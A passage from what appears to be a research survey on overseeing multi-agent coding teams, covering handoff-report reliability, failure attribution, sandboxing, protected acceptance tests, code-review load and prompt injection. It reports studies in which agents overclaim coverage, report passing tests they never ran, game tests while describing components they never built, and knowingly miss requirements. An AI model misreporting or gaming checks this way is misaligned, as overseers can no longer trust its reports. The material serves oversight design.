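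They also conclude that loops of criticism and revision make a team more robust, because Table-Critic kept succeeding at over 89% of its tasks when its plans were faulty. But Table-Critic and MetaGPT do different work, so the difference in robustness may come from the tasks. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* compares three team structures on four kinds of task. When some agents made deliberate errors, performance fell by 5.5% in teams where one agent directed two others that also talked to each other. In the other two structures, it fell by 10.5% and 23.7%. This modestly supports using an orchestrator, at least when some workers are unreliable.

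### Treating coordination as a separate layer

Two teams usually differ in their models, tools and prompts as well as in how they coordinate. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) propose separating coordination from these other differences. Their "coordination layer" is the set of rules for which agents exist, who can message whom, who makes decisions, when agents wait and how their results are combined. A researcher would change only these rules and predict beforehand what kind of error each version will make. For a coding team, this could mean comparing an orchestrator that approves every merge with one that merges any code that passes the tests.

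Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tried five sets of rules on 100 yes-or-no forecasts from a prediction market, using Claude Opus 4.6 for every agent. Three of their five predictions about the type of error were correct, but no difference between two sets of rules was statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. The forecasts are weak evidence about coding teams, but the idea is sensible, and Samway and colleagues' experiments on ProgramBench already come close to it for software.

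The paper is also misleading about how often teams fail. It cites Cemri and colleagues for failure rates of 41% to 87% "in production", but those rates come from benchmarks, and the seven systems did not all attempt the same tasks.

### Reports that the logs contradict

An orchestrator that reads only handoff reports has to assume they are accurate. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues tested this assumption in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* in September 2026. They asked agents running on 12 models to review every file in a collection, for example to audit the security of a billing service. All the files fitted into each model's context window. A file counted as read if at least one line unique to that file appeared in the output of the agent's tools.

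Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews (409 runs), the agent falsely claimed to have covered every file. In another 27.5% it did not mention the gap, and in the remaining fifth it admitted it. Only 366 runs covered every file, so even if the agent claimed full coverage in all of them, fewer than half of such claims would have been true.

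Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, while agents that had opened every file missed 32.4%.

The experiment in which requiring agents to use workers helped them find more defects also examined the agents' reports. Complete reviews became more common, but the reports on incomplete ones did not become more honest. With workers, 83% to 100% of the reports on incomplete reviews, depending on the model, did not disclose the gap. For the Claude models, this share was higher than when they worked alone. The reviews that stayed incomplete despite the extra help may have differed from the rest, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that delegation makes a model less honest. An orchestrator may also have believed a worker that overstated its coverage. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's admission that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims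 from subagents to users without verifying them".

The benchmark has only five scenarios, which the researchers made demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. The figure from ordinary work is lower but still high. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real sessions with the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. In one session, an agent reported that its change ensured the database tables would exist, but the code it relied on discarded every command for creating them. The user found out only by restarting the server.

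These reports were written for users. If handoff reports were equally unreliable and their errors were independent, the chance that all four workers on the bill splitter sent accurate reports would be 0.63⁴, or about 16%. Many of the errors would be minor, but the orchestrator could not tell which from the reports alone.

Some of an agent's claims are easy to check against its log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes an agent that reported "All tests pass" after only searching through the test files, and its log contained no command that ran a test. A harness can prevent this by running the tests itself and attaching the results to the report, along with a list of the files the worker opened and changed.

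Checking other claims requires reading the log. Yang, He and colleagues built a detector in which GPT-6 Astra compares each claim with the record of the work. It scored 93% on a measure that accounts for both missed problems and false alarms, about 13 points higher than the same model when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. Such a detector could run as a separate agent to keep the full log out of the orchestrator's context window, but the extra reading would increase the team's token use.

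Reports of failure seem to need less checking than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents build other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete. They contradicted none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure. In one of the nine false reports, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a final file that differed from every version it had run.

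### Finding the agent and the step at fault

After a run fails, the orchestrator has to decide whose work to correct. Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step that caused the failure. The decisive step is commonly defined as the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

The leftover cent shows why the last error in a log can be a poor guide to the cause of a failure. The bill splitter crashed in the settlement module, but the decisive step came earlier, when the orchestrator wrote an interface with no rule about remainders. If the orchestrator attributes the crash to the settlement worker, that worker may make its code ignore small differences, which would stop the crash but still leave Ana a cent short.

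*MAESTRO* (2026) reports that failed runs often finish without any clear error signal, and that different judge models disagree about the cause of the same failure. The cause is harder to find in longer runs. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how one wrong fact or tool call can spread through later exchanges until the original mistake is hard to recognise.

In a 2025 study that Pitre and colleagues cite, Zhang and colleagues asked language models which agent and which step had caused a run to fail. The best method for finding the agent was right in 53.5% of cases, but the best method for finding the step was right in only 14.2%. An orchestrator this inaccurate would often send feedback to the wrong worker. Those models are now outdated, so newer ones may do considerably better.

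People have to read long logs to establish what caused each failure, which hinders progress. *Aegis* avoids this by inserting errors into successful runs, which produced 9,533 logs in which the faulty agent is known. A method that finds inserted errors may still do worse on natural ones, particularly when several agents contributed to the failure. If the harness can restore an earlier state of the project, the orchestrator can test a suspected step more directly by correcting it, continuing from there and checking whether the program now works. It may have to repeat this several times to get a reliable result, because a model's output varies.

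### Will better models solve these problems?

Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone will not be enough, because even an organisation of capable people can fail if it is badly designed. Their repairs to ChatDev support part of this argument, since they improved the system without changing its model. But they don't show how much a better model would have helped.

Later results suggest that a stronger model can help a lot. MetaGPT solved 85.9% of HumanEval with GPT-4 in 2023, and 99% with GPT-5 in Jia and colleagues' tests without planted faults. HumanEval is easy for current models, so this is weak evidence about large projects. On harder programs, Lyu and colleagues found that teams had a smaller advantage over newer single agents, although most of that change came from a few tasks. A smaller advantage also doesn't show that teams fail less often.

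Other failures have not clearly declined. Smyth and colleagues found that, within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were about as likely as weaker ones to give a misleading account of an incomplete review. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers and found substantial progress on short web tasks, narrowly defined coding and choosing a single tool. Long tasks and coordination remained difficult, but only two of the papers were mainly about coordination.

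Whether a stronger model would help probably depends on the kind of failure. It should make fewer reasoning mistakes and might notice that the bill splitter's interface has no rule for remainders. It can't follow a rule it hasn't been given, but it might ask, or read the other worker's code if the harness allows this. The system's designers would still have to decide what information each agent can see and which agents can change shared code.

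### What the older logs can say about current teams

Most of the systems that Cemri and colleagues studied differ from current products in important ways. For example, ChatDev and MetaGPT had fixed roles, and workers in current products usually have separate context windows.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) argues that three of the fourteen failures (repeating steps, losing part of the conversation and restarting the conversation) do not arise when each agent has its own context. Together they make up about 21% of the failures in the older logs. The argument probably goes too far, because a worker can still repeat a failed command within its own conversation, and compaction can remove an instruction from that conversation. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a test in which single agents reread files and repeated failed tool calls during long programming conversations.

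The fourteen failures are still useful as a checklist, and several resemble problems in newer teams, such as the duplicated designs at Cursor. The percentages are much less useful, because they depend on the old models, the mix of tasks and how each system passed messages. Estimating how often current teams fail in each way would require new logs from products such as Codex and Claude Code, and single-agent runs on the same tasks, all labelled the same way.

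## Human oversight of a team of coding agents

Agents in a team often accept one another's mistakes, and their final reports can hide unfinished work, so the people in charge need their own ways to find and correct errors. In late 2025, most organisations kept control by giving agents little freedom. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed developers whose agents were in use or on trial in fields such as banking and health care. Of the 60 agents covered by one question, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. On a separate question, 74% of developers said that people checked the results.

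The survey drew partly on the researchers' own networks, and many of the agents did not write software. Pan and colleagues note that coding agents are a rare case in which compilers and tests can check the work quickly, which makes longer runs more practical. *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (Groth, 2026) describes a far looser arrangement at the software company Cindori, where Groth is the only person and orchestrators direct many worker agents. In five days in autumn 2026, the team merged 662 pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) into a single product. Nobody can approve every step such a team takes, so a supervisor has to choose where to intervene.

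### Approving the specification and interfaces

A misunderstanding is easiest to correct before any worker starts, when the correction changes a few lines of text instead of several modules. The bill splitter's interfaces fit on one page, and somebody who knows how friends share expenses might read them and ask who pays the leftover cent, or whether the file can contain refunds.

This review delays the whole team, because no worker can safely start until it ends. The delay is small for a long project. Bun's creator, for example, spent about three hours discussing the translation rules before 11 days of work. But one approval may not be enough, since interfaces often change while agents are coding. A harness could request a new approval only when a change affects what users see.

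A precise specification can still describe the wrong program. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) calls the difference between what people want and what they wrote down the "requirement gap". It argues that in a changing world nobody can generally certify that this gap has closed.

Agents may also knowingly depart from an approved requirement. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents that consider a correct solution and then choose one that misses the requirement, for a reason they find acceptable. In one example, DeepSeek V4 Flash described its choice as "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". A supervisor might catch this by reading the model's reasoning, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models' reasoning is becoming harder to monitor.

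### Limiting each worker's permissions

Permissions limit the damage a worker can do, whether it makes a mistake or follows a malicious instruction. The ledger worker, for example, needs to edit only `ledger.py` and its tests, and does not need internet access. Isolation enforces such limits from outside the agent, usually through the operating system or a container (a closed-off environment for running programs).

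*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) examines the source code of eleven harnesses, using versions from July 2026. The table summarises how each one isolates commands and limits workers.

| Harness | Isolation | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Linux, macOS and Windows | Parallel; the harness tracks how deeply they nest |
| Gemini CLI | Linux, macOS and Windows | One at a time, each with its own set of tools |
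| Claude Code | Available, but the user must turn it on | Parallel; can start workers of their own |
| OpenHands | Containers or remote machines | Parallel; can start workers of their own |
| Hermes | Only with a container or remote machine | Three at once; no nesting by default |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | Optional containers | None |
| OpenCode | None | Parallel; no nesting by default |
| Mistral Vibe | None | One at a time; no nesting |
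| Pi | None by default | Optional extension; four at once, no limit on nesting |
| OpenClaw | None | Parallel; can start workers of their own |
| Aider | None | None |

Pi's developers defend their choice by arguing that a partial sandbox "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Barbaste and colleagues compared the designs but did not test how well any of them contains an agent.

Harnesses also differ in which actions need approval. OpenCode allows almost everything inside the project folder by default. Codex and Claude Code apply fixed rules first and can have a language model assess actions that the rules do not settle. If the reviewing model in Codex takes too long or returns a malformed answer, Codex refuses the action. In Claude Code, a background worker can't ask a person for permission, so the harness denies any request that would need a person's approval.

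An agent could bypass its restrictions if it could start a worker with wider permissions. Hermes prevents this by giving a worker only tools that its parent agent also has, and OpenCode applies the parent's prohibitions to its workers.

Strict limits take time to set up and can stop a worker from repairing a fault just outside its own files. Cursor relaxed its limits for this reason. Permissions also don't catch ordinary bugs, such as a rounding error that a ledger worker makes in `ledger.py`, a file it is allowed to edit.

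### Keeping acceptance tests out of the agents' reach

Acceptance tests check whether the finished program does what the customer asked for. An agent that can edit them can make a faulty program pass by weakening a test. The harness should therefore store the tests outside the workers' copies of the project and run them itself on the merged program. Codex similarly makes a few important folders read-only, even when they are inside a folder the agent may edit.

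Someone still has to write good tests. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) recommends designing the first checks without access to the code, so that the checks and the code are less likely to reflect the same misreading of the specification. Having a separate agent write the checks doesn't fully solve the problem. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), four coding agents wrote checks from specifications for 291 tasks. Depending on the agent, the checks missed a violation on 18% to 35% of tasks and rejected correct code on 15% to 27%. A person should therefore read at least the most important tests, and reread them when the requirements change.

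Even good tests can leave out part of the request. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked GitHub's Copilot agent, running on either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library. The agent had a working original to copy. It could never read the code of the 222 tests, but in 12 of the 18 runs it could run them and see which failed.

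| Runs | Tests passed | Runs in which part of the library was missing or unused |
|---|---|---|
| 6 without access to the tests | 148 to 189 | 0 |
| 11 in which the agent used the tests | 221 or 222 | 7 |
| 1 in which the agent had access but never ran them | 161 | 0 |

The tests needed a demonstration page that used the library. In seven runs, the agent wrote some of the tested behaviour directly into that page. One GPT-5.5 run passed 221 tests with a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, yet its final report listed reusable components.

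Instructions helped only one of the models. Every run's instructions required reusable parts, and in half of the runs with access to the tests, they also warned that the tests were an aid and not the goal. With this warning, Claude Opus 4.7 connected its library properly in all three runs. GPT-5.5 left most of its library unused in both runs in which it ran the tests.

Ma and colleagues confirmed the problem by replacing library functions with ones that did nothing. In one affected run, all 29 tests of column resizing still passed, whereas 12 of them failed in a run with a properly connected library. A harness could apply the same check to the bill splitter by disabling `shares` in `ledger.py`. If the whole-program tests still pass, either they do not cover expense splitting or another file contains its own copy of the arithmetic.

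The experiment covered one task, with three runs per model and setting, so it can't show how common this behaviour is. It also tested single agents instead of teams. But an orchestrator that judges workers only by test results could face the same problem.

### Tracing code to a work order

When a fault appears, a supervisor needs to know which worker wrote the code and what instructions it had. Git already records the commit that last changed each line, and the harness can attach the work order, the worker's name and the model to that commit. In Groth's system, each job has an entry in the project's task list, and the worker submits its changes in a separate pull request. With such a record, a supervisor could trace the bill splitter's crash to the missing rule about leftover cents.

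Reviewers can also use the record to find code that nobody requested. They seem to value knowing the reason for a change more than knowing how AI helped to make it. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Asked for the two most helpful ways to ease code review, 26% chose more context on the author's intentions, and 10% chose more context on how the author had made the change and how well they understood it.

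Keeping these records takes little effort if the harness writes them automatically. They are less reliable if an agent writes them or can change them later. Pi's session history is append-only, so it can serve as a full record, whereas Hermes has no such log. Even a complete record can't show whether the code is correct or the work order was sensible.

### Reading the merged code

One person can read only a small part of what a large team produces. Suppose a careful reviewer reads 300 lines an hour. The agents that translated Bun worked through 535,496 lines in 11 days, or about 48,700 a day. If the new code was about as long as the old, someone reviewing for eight hours a day could read 2,400 lines, or 5% of the daily output. The median reviewer in Newman and colleagues' survey spent only 6 to 10 hours a week on review, and at eight hours a week the share falls to 1%.

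Groth's team merged 662 pull requests in five days, or about 132 a day. A full-time reviewer would have 3.6 minutes for each, and one with only eight hours a week would have 43 seconds. At Cursor's peak of 1,000 commits an hour, a reviewer would have 3.6 seconds per commit. One person could not review this many changes properly, even reading twice as fast.

Reviewers therefore have to choose what to read. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) used simple features, such as the size of a change and the types of file it touched, to rank pull requests from agents. The top 20% contained 69% of those that took the most effort to review. Reading only the top 20% would leave Groth's team with about 26 pull requests a day, or 18 minutes each for a full-time reviewer. But effort is a poor measure of danger, because a one-line change to a password check is quick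 to read and can do great harm.

Reading code can reveal problems that tests do not measure, such as code that will be hard to change later. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied maintainability in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* They removed functions from real projects and had an agent rewrite the functions until the existing tests passed. An agent then attempted the project's next task, once on the rewritten code and once on the original human code.

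Across four models and four benchmarks, agents solved fewer follow-up tasks on agent-written code than on human-written code in 12 of the 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 percentage points. They did better on agent-written code in three comparisons and equally well in one. The usual measures of the agent's rewrite, such as length and complexity, did not predict which version would fail. Changes to how the code checked its input or handled errors, such as returning an empty value where the original stopped with an error, predicted this better. When only one version succeeded, such a change raised the odds that it was the human one by a factor of 1.8.

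Each comparison used one run per task with models that are now outdated, and the researchers could not explain most of the failures. But Lyu and colleagues also found that new error checks often broke programs on ProgramBench, so changes to input checks and error handling are a sensible place for a reviewer to start.

Studies of ordinary projects are less clear. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that, on several measures of quality and maintenance, agents differ more from one another than from people. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) reports that files created by agents receive less maintenance than files created by people, though perhaps because developers avoid code they do not understand. People do most of the maintenance on the agents' files, and agents do only about 17%.

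Reviewing also tires people out. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 56% of respondents found it more draining than before AI-assisted programming, while 24% disagreed. Many also said their reviews were now more often less thorough than they wanted.

### Stopping a run

A supervisor must be able to stop the workers as well as the orchestrator. In Claude Code, stopping an agent also stops the workers linked to it. Mini-SWE-Agent has automatic limits on steps, cost and time. These limits would end a runaway loop like those Cursor saw with GPT-5.6 Sol, even if nobody was watching.

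Stopping the agents early may leave half-finished modules that do not work together. OpenCode saves the state of the project's files at each step, so a user who stops the agents can return to an earlier state. Restoring the files does not undo actions outside the project, such as sending an email or changing a live database.

A stop button is also useless until somebody notices a problem. If a team worked as fast as Groth's and its supervisor checked it only once a day, the agents could merge more than a hundred changes on top of a fault before anyone saw it.

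### Naming a responsible person

Somebody has to settle disputed requirements, approve a release and answer for its faults. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), open-source projects have introduced policies that generally permit AI help but require disclosure, human involvement and accountability.

Naming a responsible person makes it harder for everyone to assume that somebody else has checked, though it does not itself find bugs. That assumption is a problem in code review. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 49% of respondents said that code authors were unable to explain or justify a change more often than before AI-assisted programming, and 26% said less often. One reviewer complained of "zero responsibility on the authors".

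The main drawback of human oversight is the time it takes from the person responsible for the team's merges. Someone who must answer for 132 merges a day but can't slow the team down is responsible in name only. That person therefore needs the authority to pause merging when review falls behind, even though this gives up some of the speed the team was meant to provide.

### Risks that spread between agents

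Some risks arise because agents rely on one another. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) analysed them for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. The report covers teams in which one organisation controls all the agents. Its main examples are invented, so they show how failures can happen but not how often.

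In one example, a forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units as 105,000. A second agent orders materials for the larger number. A third receives both the forecast and confirmation that the materials are on their way, so two sources appear to support the wrong number. The same could happen in a software team if an orchestrator copied a worker's mistaken claim about units into every later work order. Requiring a file and line number, or a test result, for each important claim would make such errors easier to trace, but it would also mean longer reports and more checking.

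Reid and colleagues also distinguish two reasons why reviewers may agree on a wrong answer. Reviewers built on the same model can share a blind spot even if they never communicate, and using a different model or different evidence helps with this. Reviewers that see one another's opinions may also drop a correct objection to match the others. The harness can reduce this conformity by collecting each reviewer's verdict before showing it the others.

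Text from outside the team is a further danger. A web page or a comment in downloaded code may contain instructions meant to take control of an agent, an attack known as prompt injection. A worker that reads these instructions may copy them into its handoff report, where the orchestrator could mistake them for the worker's own advice. Reid and colleagues warn that one malicious prompt can affect every agent built on the same model.

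Some harnesses have partial defences. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenHands labels text from the project as untrusted, while Hermes scans project instructions for known attacks and blocks files that match. A worker may drop such a label when it summarises the text, so it is safer to deny workers that read outside material permission to edit or publish code, and to make the orchestrator ask a person before it acts on an unexpected request in those workers' reports.

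### Can an orchestrator replace part of human review?

Some companies have already removed people from code review. Newman and colleagues quote the software company StrongDM's instruction to its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." The reading calculation partly supports this position, because requiring people to read everything would slow a large team to the speed of its reviewers. In the same survey, 78% of respondents said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had made them faster. Groth has a fresh agent review each pull request, and Amazon's team did not review the code of its AWS emulator.

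Others insist on human review of every change. Newman and colleagues point to the security organisation OWASP and the Linux distribution Debian, which cite security and human responsibility in their guidelines. In their survey, developers who used AI for review did not find it easier to keep up with the volume of changes, and 54% said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time.

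*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 3,109 pull requests. Projects merged 45.2% of those reviewed only by AI and 68.4% of those reviewed only by people. People may have chosen to review the more promising changes, so the gap does not prove that AI reviews are worse.

An orchestrator that misunderstands the specification may put the mistake in its work orders and then approve code that repeats it. A fresh agent that sees the specification and the code, but not the orchestrator's conversation, is probably a better reviewer.

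The case for replacing people is strongest for checking definite conditions, such as whether a module matches its interface or every work order has a passing test. It is weakest for deciding what the program should do, which risks are acceptable and whether the tests measure the right things. Human review already seems to be moving towards such decisions, since 71% of the people Newman and colleagues asked said their reviews had shifted towards matters such as design and intent. But some developers want to keep reading code because that is how they learn what is happening in the product, and they will need that knowledge to judge its design.

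A supervisor can also have people check a random sample of the merges the orchestrator approves, to estimate how many contain serious faults. In Pan and colleagues' case studies, teams that used a model to judge results sent uncertain cases to experts and had people check a random sample of the rest. If a person reads 30 randomly chosen merges and finds no serious fault, the true fault rate could still be almost 10%, because at that rate a sample of 30 would contain no faults about 5% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 clean merges. At 15 minutes each, reading 30 merges takes seven and a half hours, about what the median reviewer already spends on review in a week, and reading 300 takes 75 hours.
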